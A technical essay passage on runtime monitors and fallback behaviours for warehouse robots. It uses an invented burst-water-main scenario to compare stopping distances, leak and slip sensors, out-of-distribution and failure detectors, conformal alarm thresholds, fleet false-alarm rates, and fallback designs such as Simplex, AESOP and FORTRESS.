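Slowing robots after each warning barely reduces throughput. If four real leaks and fifty false alarms a year each slowed one aisle for an hour, aisles would run below full speed for 54 of the site's 73,000 aisle-hours, less than 0.1%. A late alarm is dangerous. A robot on dry concrete needs about 0.8 metres to slow from 2 to 1.27 m/s, so a warning just before it reaches the water is enough. Once on the wet floor, it needs 1.8 metres, and it can't stop within its zone until it has slowed. If the flow switch on the sprinkler main delays its alarm by ten seconds to rule out a harmless pressure surge, a robot at full speed travels 20 metres before the alarm sounds.

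The exact wording of Negri's proposed requirements for Amazon's logistics robot matters a great deal. The robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance, in 95% of cases. For unfamiliar data or a degraded sensor, it must issue a speed reduction to 0.5 m/s or less within 2.0 seconds. If the robot issues the command at the end of those two seconds while moving at 2 m/s, it travels 4 metres before the command and, at an effective grip of 0.1, another 1.9 metres before it reaches 0.5 m/s. If it must have reached 0.5 m/s by the end of the two seconds, braking alone takes 1.5 seconds, which leaves half a second for everything else.

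Negri also limits speed by distance, to 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre. A robot that obeys this rule can stop in time for a stationary person, even on the wet floor, if it detects them and starts to slow about 4 metres away. The rule can't help when someone steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead.

A permanent limit is worth the extra travel time at those blind corners. If only 10 metres of a 50-metre run need the lower speed, the run takes about 12% longer instead of 38%. The invented site could apply the limit at crossings, rack ends and exits, and rely on warnings in the long stretches where a robot can see far enough ahead. People may also appear in those stretches during an evacuation, so the alarm still has to come early.

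The site could also improve the floor. In *Development and validation of the TexCoMP model*, one tile coated with epoxy and embedded plastic beads still had a friction coefficient of about 0.62 when wet. With that much friction and all its weight on braked wheels, a robot would stop from full speed within its 1.2-metre zone, without an alarm. The test measured the friction of shoes, so the site would have to repeat it with its robots' wheels, and again after a few months of traffic had worn down the beads.

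## Detecting that conditions have left the design envelope

Letting robots drive at full speed until a warning arrives saves travel time, but the site then depends on the warning. Warnings come from runtime monitors, which check the robot or its surroundings during operation and raise an alarm when an assumption fails. Direct sensors measure a quantity the designers listed, such as water on the floor. Out-of-distribution detectors score how much an input differs from the training data. Failure monitors track the robot's actions and progress for signs that its task is going wrong.

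### Direct sensors

Leak sensors, smoke detectors and slip monitors each check one assumption in the table. They measure physical quantities, so an engineer can calculate the alarm limits from mechanics without recordings of floods. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues argue in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) that real conditions can violate the assumptions behind even careful testing, so robots should keep checking them while they work. A direct sensor is the simplest way to do this.

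A slip monitor compares the robot's speed over the floor, *v*, with the speed *w* at which the surface of its tyres turns. During braking, the slip is

*s* = (*v* − *w*)/*v*,

which is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. If the laser scanner shows the robot passing the shelves at 1.8 m/s while its tyres turn at 1.2 m/s, the slip is 0.33. The site could measure the slip during hard braking on its own dry floor and set the limit somewhat above that. The two speeds must come from different sensors. A robot that estimates *v* from its wheels will compute a slip of zero however far it slides.

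These sensors can miss hazards too. A leak sensor at a low point doesn't register a puddle on higher ground, and the air sampling at Andover missed a fire. They also can't cover a quantity that nobody listed, so if the designers never thought of dust from a burst sack of cement, the robot probably has no dust sensor.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector needs no list of causes. It takes the features that a learned model computes from an image, which are a long row of numbers, and measures how far they lie from the features of the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *d*, given by

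*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

Here *z* is the feature vector of the current input and *μ* is the average feature vector over the training data. The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, *d* is also high for unusual combinations of features. If bright images in the training data nearly always contain sharp shadows, a bright image without shadows has a high *d*, even though neither property is unusual alone.

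*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models often plan several actions at once. *VLA-FAIL* computes a distance for each planned action and uses the largest, so one unusual feature vector is enough to raise the score.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how well this general kind of detection works on simulated tabletop tasks. They compared 500 ordinary starting scenes with 1,400 in which they had changed one of seven things: the background, camera, lighting, image noise, layout, wording of the instruction or starting position of the robot. A classifier trained on examples of these changes achieved an AUROC of 0.945. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed scene scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary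 one, so guessing gives 0.5. A distance measure that used only ordinary scenes for comparison reached 0.818.

The lower figure is the better guide to unforeseen changes, because people can't collect training examples of a change they haven't thought of. Even the classifier, which flagged every changed camera view, flagged only 61% of changed layouts, a category that includes a carton in an aisle.

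A distance also reflects only what the features contain, so clear water on the floor may not raise the score.

### Failure monitors

Many learned arms plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Suppose an arm plans 16 actions and carries out 8. The last 8 actions of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, and a monitor can compare them. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor built around this comparison. Each time the arm plans, Sentinel's fast component, STAC, samples many possible plans, measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets over the overlap, and adds the result to a running total. A robot that switches repeatedly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total. STAC needs many samples because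 both routes may be good, and two single plans could differ by chance.

STAC can't detect when a robot consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also sends the video so far, a description of the task and the elapsed time to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to answer. They accept this delay because a lack of progress rarely needs urgent intervention. That is reasonable for an arm at a table, but less so for a mobile robot stalled in front of an exit.

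*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the internal features of a VLA model instead of its plans. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks, turns these features into a failure score in under a millisecond. The detector needs no extra samples, but someone has to collect the failed runs, which is expensive with real robots and could be dangerous near people.

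A successor, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), avoids that requirement. It fits a linear function to a VLA model's internal activations, using only successful runs, to estimate the fraction of the task remaining. The failure score is the amount by which this estimate exceeds the fraction that should remain at that time. For example, ten seconds into a task that normally takes 20, the expected fraction is 0.5, so an estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3. Being ahead of schedule never raises an alarm.

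### From a score to an alarm threshold

A slip of 0.33 means something by itself, but a feature distance of 37 does not. Someone has to decide how high a score must be before it triggers an alarm, and many of these monitors use conformal calibration. In its simplest form, a developer records *n* successful runs in normal conditions, takes the highest score from each and sorts these from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a fraction *α* of successful runs, the developer sets the threshold at the score in position

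*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*),

rounded up. With 99 runs and *α* = 5%, *k* is 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score.

If the next successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, then its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the probability that the run exceeds it is at most 5%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is poor.

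The number of recorded runs limits how strict the bound can be. Since *k* can't exceed *n*, ten runs support a bound of 1 in 11 at best, or about 9%. A 5% bound needs at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% bound needs 999.

SAFE varies the threshold during the run. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful runs at that point, plus a margin, and the bound still applies to the run as a whole. *FailureSpot* (2026) reuses this threshold to estimate when a failure began. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because some of their tasks vary greatly in length. Warehouse trips also vary greatly in length, since a robot may have to wait at a crossing.

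The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, and so does one that raises an alarm at random in 5% of runs. Agia (2026) acknowledges in his thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, that Sentinel has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and says that providing one would also require data from failed runs.

The bound also no longer holds when conditions change. If a pipe bursts, the next run is on a wet floor and is not exchangeable with 99 runs on a dry one. The false-alarm rate could then be higher or lower than 5%, and a detection rate measured on dry-floor failures may no longer apply. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) identify this weakness in SAFE. They add deliberately altered runs, with clutter or reworded instructions, to the training and calibration data. This improves the results,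 but they say it doesn't restore the guarantee for arbitrary changes, and that performance may still degrade in conditions unlike the altered runs.

Combining monitors also weakens the bound. If either of two monitors can raise the alarm and each has a 5% bound on its false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 10%. A developer could keep it at 5% by giving each monitor a 2.5% bound, which needs at least 39 recorded runs.

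### How well the failure monitors performed

Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures across simulated and real tasks, and 18% more than either of its components alone. In one simulated task in Agia's thesis, two mobile robots closed a box whose size he had changed beyond anything in the training demonstrations. STAC detected 99% of the resulting failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. In tests where robots mostly failed by consistently doing the wrong thing, STAC alone detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7%.

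On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. This is encouraging, but the sample is small: a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. Agia also set the threshold for this test at the 95th percentile of ten successful runs, which are too few to support a 5% bound on the false alarm rate.

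The main test of SAFE was whether it could detect failures in tasks absent from its training. Its better version reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on such tasks in simulation, against 0.74 for the best alternative. STAC beat it on one of the four simulated benchmarks. The real-robot test used 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

Of the 2026 successors covered here, Progress Probes has the strongest real-robot result against SAFE. On unfamiliar tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.60 and 0.51 for the two versions of SAFE and 0.46 for STAC. These figures come from 120 runs on one arm, and the designers of Progress Probes ran the comparison themselves. In simulation, SAFE did slightly better on familiar tasks and the two were almost equal on unfamiliar ones. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, report up to 11.7%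 better balanced accuracy than the best earlier classifier, but the two studies used different robots and measures, so it isn't clear which successor is better.

SAFECAST is more relevant to changed conditions because Rajaprakash and colleagues tested it on a real arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With one VLA model, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, while an alarm on every run would have scored 0.77. With another, it raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Constant alarms score well when most runs fail and would be useless in a warehouse, but a detector that can't beat them on this measure isn't ready to be used for safety.

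### Were any of the changes sudden?

In most of these tests, the conditions were already different when the run began, but a few other experiments changed something partway through. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) describes a system that watches for objects moving during a task. Its median detection time was 2.4 seconds when an object jumped and 4.6 seconds when the object was still moving as the gripper closed. A warehouse robot at top speed would travel 4.8 and 9.2 metres in those times, although a monitor designed for a mobile robot might well be faster.

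| Monitor | What the testers changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (Agia) | Size or position of objects | Before the run |
| SAFE (*SAFE*) | The task | Before the run |
| Progress Probes (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | The task | Before the run |
| SAFECAST (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | Clutter, objects, tasks, lighting, starting position, wording | Before the run |
| Keypoint system (*Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*) | Position of an object | During the run |

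Some sudden physical events occurred in the SAFE tests. In one example, an object slipped out of the gripper and the detector then raised an alarm. But the robot's own mistakes caused these events, and the tests did not include environmental changes such as a wheel losing grip or smoke filling the room.

Researchers who inject sudden changes tend to keep them mild. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), the experimenters shifted a real robot's gripper or its target, but kept the object visible and within reach, and excluded trials that the robot could not recover from. This is reasonable for a study of recovery, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for safety. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) covers ten learned policies in simulation. A push on the arm reduced success by 4.2 percentage points on average, and a block slipping from the gripper reduced it by 4.9 points in the runs where it happened.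 The policies coped fairly well with those disturbances, but these figures don't measure whether a monitor would have noticed them.

Detection speed is usually measured from the start of the run, which is also unhelpful for sudden changes. In simulation, the Progress Probes monitor raised its alarm 60% of the way through the run on average. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, it had detected 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. Site operators need to know the delay from the moment the water arrives, because it is part of the reaction time in the stopping calculation.

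### False alarms across a fleet

Suppose that each of the 100 robots in the invented warehouse checks its camera image once a minute for 20 hours, and that 0.1% of checks in normal conditions give a false alarm. The fleet makes

100 × 60 × 20 = 120,000

checks a day, which produces 120 false alarms. The earlier injury calculation assumed four leaks a year, each catching ten robots. Even if every one of those robots raised an alarm, there would be 40 real alarms a year among about 43,800 false ones. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. If each false alarm slowed an aisle for an hour, the aisles would run slowly for about 45% of their working time, even after allowing for overlaps.

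A site could instead require three of the ten robots in an aisle to raise an alarm in the same minute. If their errors are independent, the chance of this happening by accident is about

120 × 0.001³ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

per aisle per minute, where 120 is the number of ways to pick three robots from ten. Ten aisles over 1,200 minutes give 12,000 opportunities a day, so a false alarm would occur about once every 700 days, or roughly every two years.

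Scores from robots that share a model are unlikely to be independent. The robots have the same parameters, training data and threshold, so nearly identical images produce nearly identical scores, and robots in one aisle receive similar images. When low sun shines through an open dock door, it can dazzle all ten cameras at once, and if the training data contained no such glare, all ten scores rise together. A faulty software update would also affect the whole fleet at once.

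Even a small share of false alarms with a common cause makes the vote unreliable. If one in a hundred of a robot's false alarms has a cause that affects every robot in its aisle, shared false alarms occur at a rate of 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per aisle per minute. The site then gets 0.12 false aisle alarms a day, or one about every eight days instead of every two years. If the share is one in ten, the site gets more than one a day.

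Missed detections are correlated for the same reason. If the model can't distinguish clear water from sealed concrete, every robot that uses it will miss the water. Voting also delays the response, because three robots may have to encounter the water before the aisle closes. Agreement between different kinds of sensor is better evidence. Sunlight can set off a camera alarm but not a leak sensor, so alarms from both in the same aisle are unlikely to have the same harmless cause. The sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or a network.

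The site can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm might slow only the robot that raised it, for one minute, while three alarms might close the aisle. The 120 daily false alarms would then slow robots for a total of two robot-hours out of 2,000. This calculation doesn't cover whether slowing is safe in that place.

One check a minute is far too slow to catch a sudden change, since a robot at top speed covers 120 metres in that time. Ten checks a second would be 600 times as many and, at the same error rate, would produce 72,000 false alarms a day. Many would be repeats because successive images are so alike, but repeated checking still raises the chance of a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that 12.5% of the runs that eventually succeeded were above the failure threshold at the sixtieth action, while 50.7% had crossed it at least once by then.

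Conformal calibration on each run's highest score accounts for these repeated checks, but a bound per run can still allow many false alarms. If each robot makes 20 trips an hour, the fleet makes 40,000 trips a day, so a 5% bound permits 2,000 false alarms a day and a 0.1% bound permits 40. The 0.1% bound requires 999 calibration trips, which the fleet would complete in about half an hour, but those trips would share the same light and traffic. A developer would have to sample trips from different shifts and seasons before treating them as representative of the year.

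### Noticing something odd and knowing that it is dangerous

In the changed scenes that Zhu and colleagues created, more than half of the runs (751 of 1,400) still succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for changed camera views. In Agia's box-closing test, the detectors that compared camera images with those from normal runs raised an alarm on every run with an unfamiliar box, including all the successful ones. The alarms correctly identified the box as unfamiliar but did not indicate whether the robots could close it.

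Detectors can also miss real changes. Zhu and colleagues' system first decides whether a scene is unusual, and estimates the risk of failure only if it is. It classified 216 of the changed scenes as normal, so those runs received no risk score, and 45 of them failed. The system makes this decision only once, before the robot moves, so it would not detect a pipe bursting a minute later.

The method of Seligmann and colleagues raises an alarm if either the features are unfamiliar or successive plans disagree, because each signal catches failures that the other misses. With one VLA model, plan disagreement was clearly the better signal in a real block-handling task, while feature distance was somewhat better in a drawer task. Combining them makes sense, but both predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether someone will get hurt. A robot that drives through a crowd leaving the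 building to deliver its shelf has still completed its task, while one that waits for the people to pass may count as a failure.

Direct sensors have an advantage here. If a slip monitor indicates that the effective grip has fallen to 0.1, the robot can use the stopping formula to calculate a safe speed. It can't do this with a feature distance of 37, which could come from a new poster on the wall or from smoke. Further sensing may identify the cause, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The robot also needs a suitable response once it has identified the cause, as Waymo's car showed when it detected floodwater and drove on.

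Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers define in advance what the system does immediately after each alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the problem. If an alert indicates only that something is unfamiliar, the immediate action has to be acceptable whether the cause is a harmless poster or smoke. Research systems such as AESOP and FORTRESS are designed to have a suitable fallback ready before the robot needs it.

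## Choosing a fallback when stopping may not be safe

Most robots respond to a serious alarm by stopping and cutting power to their motors. On an ordinary day this works well, whether the alarm was set off by a harmless poster or by smoke. But in a flood or a fire, a stopped robot can block an exit, drop its load or get stuck in rising water. Engineers therefore need other fallbacks, and a quick way to choose between them without relying too heavily on the robot to understand what has happened.

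### The case for stopping

Stopping removes a robot's kinetic energy, which is 1,000 joules for a robot that weighs 500 kg with its load and travels at 2 m/s. On a level floor, a stopped robot needs no perception to stay still. The stop command is the same for water, smoke and a software fault, so nobody has to identify the cause first. Stopping is also easy to test, because an engineer can press the stop button a thousand times, on wet and dry floors and with every load, and measure the results.

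Gao and colleagues refer to the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then removes the power, while a category 2 stop brakes it and leaves the power on. With suitable mechanical brakes, a category 0 stop doesn't need working motor electronics. A category 2 stop can keep holding a load up, but it depends on those electronics, which may be getting wet.

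RECOLL, a demonstrator project in which people and a manufacturing robot shared a workspace, provides evidence both for and against conservative stops. Its safety rules made the robot suspend all movement whenever something unexpected happened. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues report in *Handling change during operation* that these rules were restrictive enough to prevent harm even from hazards missing from the original analysis. Yet they observed the most dangerous situations during and after emergency states, and most of those emergency states followed harmless interactions.

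The project distinguished two kinds of error state. In one, an operator confirms that the situation is under control and the robot carries on. In the other, someone has to reset the whole manufacturing cell and restart its cycle. The second seemed more dangerous, because the robot could have stopped with its load in an area where a person might be. Fogliazza and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but their finding shows that an assessment shouldn't end when the robot stops.

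### Loads, legs and exits

Gao and colleagues warn that removing power may release a load or make a robot unstable. A suction gripper with an electric pump, for example, can lose its hold soon after the pump stops. Dropping a small carton a short distance onto a conveyor does little harm, but a falling car door could injure someone whose hands are beneath it.

Even when an arm can hold its load, holding still may be a poor choice. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four fallbacks for a robot arm. Holding still reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without measurably reducing hazards. Correcting the command as little as possible, as the filters described earlier do, raised the hazard rate by 9 to 14 points. Searching for a nearby safe command raised it by 15 to 33 points. Retreating was clearly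 the best option for this arm, which could back away from the battery, but a mobile robot reversing down an aisle may have people behind it.

A humanoid must keep balancing to stand still, so cutting its power makes it fall. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, designed an emergency stop that instead brings a Unitree G1 to a stable standing posture. They recorded the real robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down, then simulated an emergency stop from many moments in those runs. At about 35% of evenly sampled moments, the stop ended in a fall or a collision. In their simulated tests, the usual cause of failure was the robot's upper body hitting something while its legs stayed still, because the stopping controller did not account for its surroundings.

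Sun and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict whether a stop would succeed. In five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but only 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, increasing the floor's friction reduced the share of unsafe moments it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot can tip over when its feet can't slip a little. Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold, which catches over 99% of unsafe states, meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, a reliability grade for industrial protective functions. That claim is too generous, because the 99% comes from simulation, at a setting that recognised only 62% of the safe states, and the grade also depends on hardware faults and the development process.

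If a humanoid can't stop safely, it can at least fall less violently. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that attempts a stop only when two separate estimates both indicate that it is feasible, and otherwise damps the joints as the robot falls. Damping is already used on commercial legged robots. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* states that the emergency button on its RBQ robot puts every joint into high damping, and advises users to allow up to about a metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground. The ISO standard for balancing robots is still a draft, so manufacturers have no agreed rule for choosing between these responses.

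Wheeled vehicles stay upright when they stop, but they can stop in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as designed but partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 another car obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. Tandon and colleagues looked for stops that caused trouble, so their list doesn't show how many stops prevented a collision. The North Beach case is the closest parallel to a warehouse, because a warehouse fleet that shares software or a network can also stop all at once.

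### Where a robot can stop, and for how long

In automated driving, a "minimal risk manoeuvre" is an action that brings a vehicle to a state of acceptable risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop made without analysing the surroundings does not qualify as one. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a stopping place can become unsafe when traffic changes, and the vehicle should then leave it as quickly as possible. Similarly, a dry spot in a warehouse may be safe for two minutes but dangerous after five.

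*Automated vehicles* also suggests excluding from the design envelope any place where a stop would lead to an unacceptable state, even if the vehicle can easily drive there. A warehouse can't keep its robots off every escape route, but it can forbid them to stop on one. A robot would cross an escape route only when the far side was clear, and if an alarm sounded while it was crossing, it would drive off the route before stopping.

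A calculation for the invented warehouse suggests that this rule is worth having. Suppose that each trip crosses one escape route 3 metres wide. A robot 1 metre long takes 2 seconds to clear it at full speed. With 100 robots making 20 trips an hour, the average number of robots on an escape route at any moment is

100 × 20 × 2 / 3,600 ≈ 1.1.

If a fire alarm stopped every robot at once, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one was standing in an escape route. Under the rule, a robot would stay in an escape route only if it had lost power or grip, or if people were in its way. Staff would still need a way to push aside a robot that had lost power.

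### Switching to a simple controller

If a robot has to do more than stop, its engineers need a controller they can trust to do it. The Simplex architecture pairs the learned controller with a simple, verified one, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The simple controller doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the decision module permits it.

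The decision module needs a description of the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller provably brings the robot back to safety. At each step, the module predicts the state that would follow from the learned controller's next command. If that state is inside the region, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over, and it can still bring the robot back to safety because the previous check established that the current state would be inside the region.

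Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated recovery regions in advance for narrow ranges of path curvature and for two versions of the simple controller. While the robot drives, the module combines the regions for the curvatures ahead and accepts a command if either version could recover from the result. This lets the learned controller keep control for longer. The module returns control to the learned controller only when the robot is well inside a central region, which adds hysteresis.

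The switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Jäger and colleagues report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults, and that it protected a real robot whose learned controller imitated recorded driving. The guarantee itself holds only under certain conditions:

- The robot is inside the recovery region when the switch happens.
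- Physical conditions stay within the range analysed at design time until the robot has recovered.
- The measurements of the robot's position and motion are accurate enough.
- The decision module and the simple controller keep working, whatever has gone wrong with the learned one.

A wet floor can violate the second condition, just as it defeats the safety filter described earlier. The equations that Jäger and colleagues use assume that the wheels never slip, so the calculated region may be too large. Grip could be added as a parameter, like curvature, but the module can't calculate grip in advance from the planned path.

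The last condition fails if both controllers depend on one camera and spray covers the lens. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated components can share design faults, which is a reason to use different algorithms or sensors. It applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that a safety component also supports the learned system that interprets the scene.

The simple controller in these designs typically stops the robot, so a warehouse that adopts the architecture unchanged still has robots stopping in exits. Jäger and colleagues' version steers the robot back to its path instead, but that path may lead into the water.

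### AESOP: keeping several fallbacks open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that chooses between fallback destinations engineers have prepared. An object detector lists what the camera captures, and an out-of-distribution detector built on a small language model compares the list with earlier normal runs. If it finds nothing similar, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and the available fallbacks. The larger model then decides whether the robot should carry on and, if not, which fallback it should take.

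The larger model is slow, so the robot has to avoid using up its options while it waits. For each fallback *i*, a planner calculates commands *u*ᵢ(0), *u*ᵢ(1) and so on, which bring the robot to the corresponding safe region within *T* steps. It also requires

*u*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ⱼ(*k*)

for every pair of fallbacks during the first *K* steps, where *K* is the longest the larger model may take to answer. All the plans therefore begin with the same movements, and the robot can make these before it knows which plan it will follow.

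Suppose a warehouse robot can either pull into a side bay 5 metres ahead or reverse out of the aisle. If deciding between them takes 3.1 seconds, a robot that continues at 2 m/s will have passed the bay by then. To keep both options open, it must average less than 1.6 m/s, and somewhat less than that to leave room for the turn.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot always has at least one reachable fallback and reaches the chosen one in time. The proof assumes that a valid plan exists at the start, that the robot moves as its equations predict and that the language model's answer arrives within *K* steps. Of these assumptions, a wet floor is most likely to violate the one about movement. The proof doesn't show that the language model chooses the right fallback.

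In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the fallback that the language model had chosen every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but didn't allow for the delay before the model's answer did so in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the alarm did so in 15%. This is strong evidence for preparing early and allowing for the delay. However, the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay with their drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The fast check ran about 19 times a second.

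Sinha and colleagues separately tested how well the model makes decisions, using written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the hazardous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. It only had to decide whether a fallback was necessary, not which one, and they acknowledge that more analysis is needed of whether the chosen fallbacks are correct. Both models they used are now far behind the best available, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. Even a faster model, if it ran in the cloud, would need a network connection, which a burst water main can cut. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the robot should do if it never receives an answer.

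### FORTRESS: planning a route when the alarm comes

AESOP's fallback destinations are fixed in advance, and its planner doesn't check whether the route to them passes a fire. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) address both problems with FORTRESS in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. FORTRESS does the slow computation during normal operation, so it only has to plan the route in an emergency.

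Engineers first describe a type of refuge in words, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone. During normal operation, a vision-language model picks out matching places in the camera image, and the robot stores their positions. Another model lists about ten general kinds of danger, such as high temperature or a chemical spill. FORTRESS then sets a threshold for each danger to detect when a new scene is closer to it than the recorded safe scenes are. When an alarm goes off, FORTRESS marks nearby areas as safe or unsafe and searches for a route around the unsafe areas to a stored refuge. If it finds none, it tries another refuge.

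Ganai and colleagues tested how well FORTRESS recognised danger, using ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They added cables, caution tape, a mock toxic spill and a person on a ladder. FORTRESS treated a person and a ladder as safe separately but a person on a ladder as dangerous, although its safe examples contained no such failure. With the best of three language models in their main comparison, it recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With the other two, its balanced accuracy was 0.73 and 0.66. The model that scored 0.73 here was the best on descriptions of boat scenes, at 0.97, so a warehouse would have to repeat the comparison with its own scenes.

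In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe route to a roof over 90% of the time, and failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. On a real drone, preparation took about 4 to 16 seconds per step. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the route planner 1.28 seconds on average. These times are good for a system that creates a new route, but a warehouse robot at top speed would travel 2.6 metres before the planner finished, so it would need to slow down while waiting. The drone also relied on external motion-capture cameras, which few warehouses have, to determine its position.

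FORTRESS surrounds each danger with an avoidance zone of fixed radius. Ganai and colleagues list changing surface friction and moving boundaries among the things it doesn't yet handle. FORTRESS might correctly mark a puddle as slippery and plan around it, but if the only way out is through the water, it can't work out how slowly the robot should go. A refuge that was dry when the robot stored it may also be flooded by the time the robot needs it, and FORTRESS can reject the refuge only if the detector recognises the water.

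### A decision table for the burst main

For the invented warehouse, engineers can compare five fallbacks before they decide whether a language model should have any part in the choice.

| Fallback | When it is suitable | Information needed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is off every escape route and the water will stay shallow | Position on the map; water depth and how fast it is rising; routes in use | The robot blocks people or gets stranded |
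| Slow down | The cause is unclear, or the floor may be wet | Grip, or a cautious assumption about it; distance to people and robots | The robot is too slow to escape deeper water |
| Leave the aisle | A clear exit is within reach before the water gets too deep | Time to the exit; grip; robots ahead; people near the exit | The robot meets people leaving, or drives into deeper water |
| Set down the load | The load makes the robot unstable or stops it leaving | Weight and contents; whether the floor below is clear; power for the lift | The load blocks the aisle or spills into the water |
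| Hand over to a person | No automatic option is acceptable and the robot can wait | Working network; a free operator; how long the robot can wait safely | The robot waits for help that never comes |

Suppose the main releases 1,500 litres a minute over 150 square metres of floor, so the water rises 1 cm a minute. If the robots can drive in up to 3 cm, they have 3 minutes. The aisle is 50 metres long, with ten robots spread evenly along it, and its only open end leads to an escape route.

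All ten robots should slow to 0.5 m/s at once. At that speed they can stop within about 30 cm even on the wet floor, and slowing down is the right response to almost every possible cause. The robot furthest from the open end needs up to 100 seconds to leave, so all of them have time to get out. But if they set off immediately, a robot would enter the escape route every 10 seconds while people were using it.

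If people need one minute to pass, the robots can wait inside the aisle and then leave with about 20 seconds to spare. If people need two minutes, only the six robots within 30 metres of the open end can still get out. The other four should stop where they are, provided nobody needs to get past them. The right fallback can therefore differ between robots in the same aisle, and depends on the evacuation as much as on the water.

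A shift supervisor who can see the escape route could help with this choice by giving all ten robots a single command, such as "wait" or "leave now". Driving the robots out one at a time would take far too long, as it did with the cars in San Francisco. *Automated vehicles* warns that a remote operator may have only two unacceptable options, leaving the vehicle where it is or moving it at the risk of causing harm. The operator is more likely to be left with only these options if the vehicle hands over control late.

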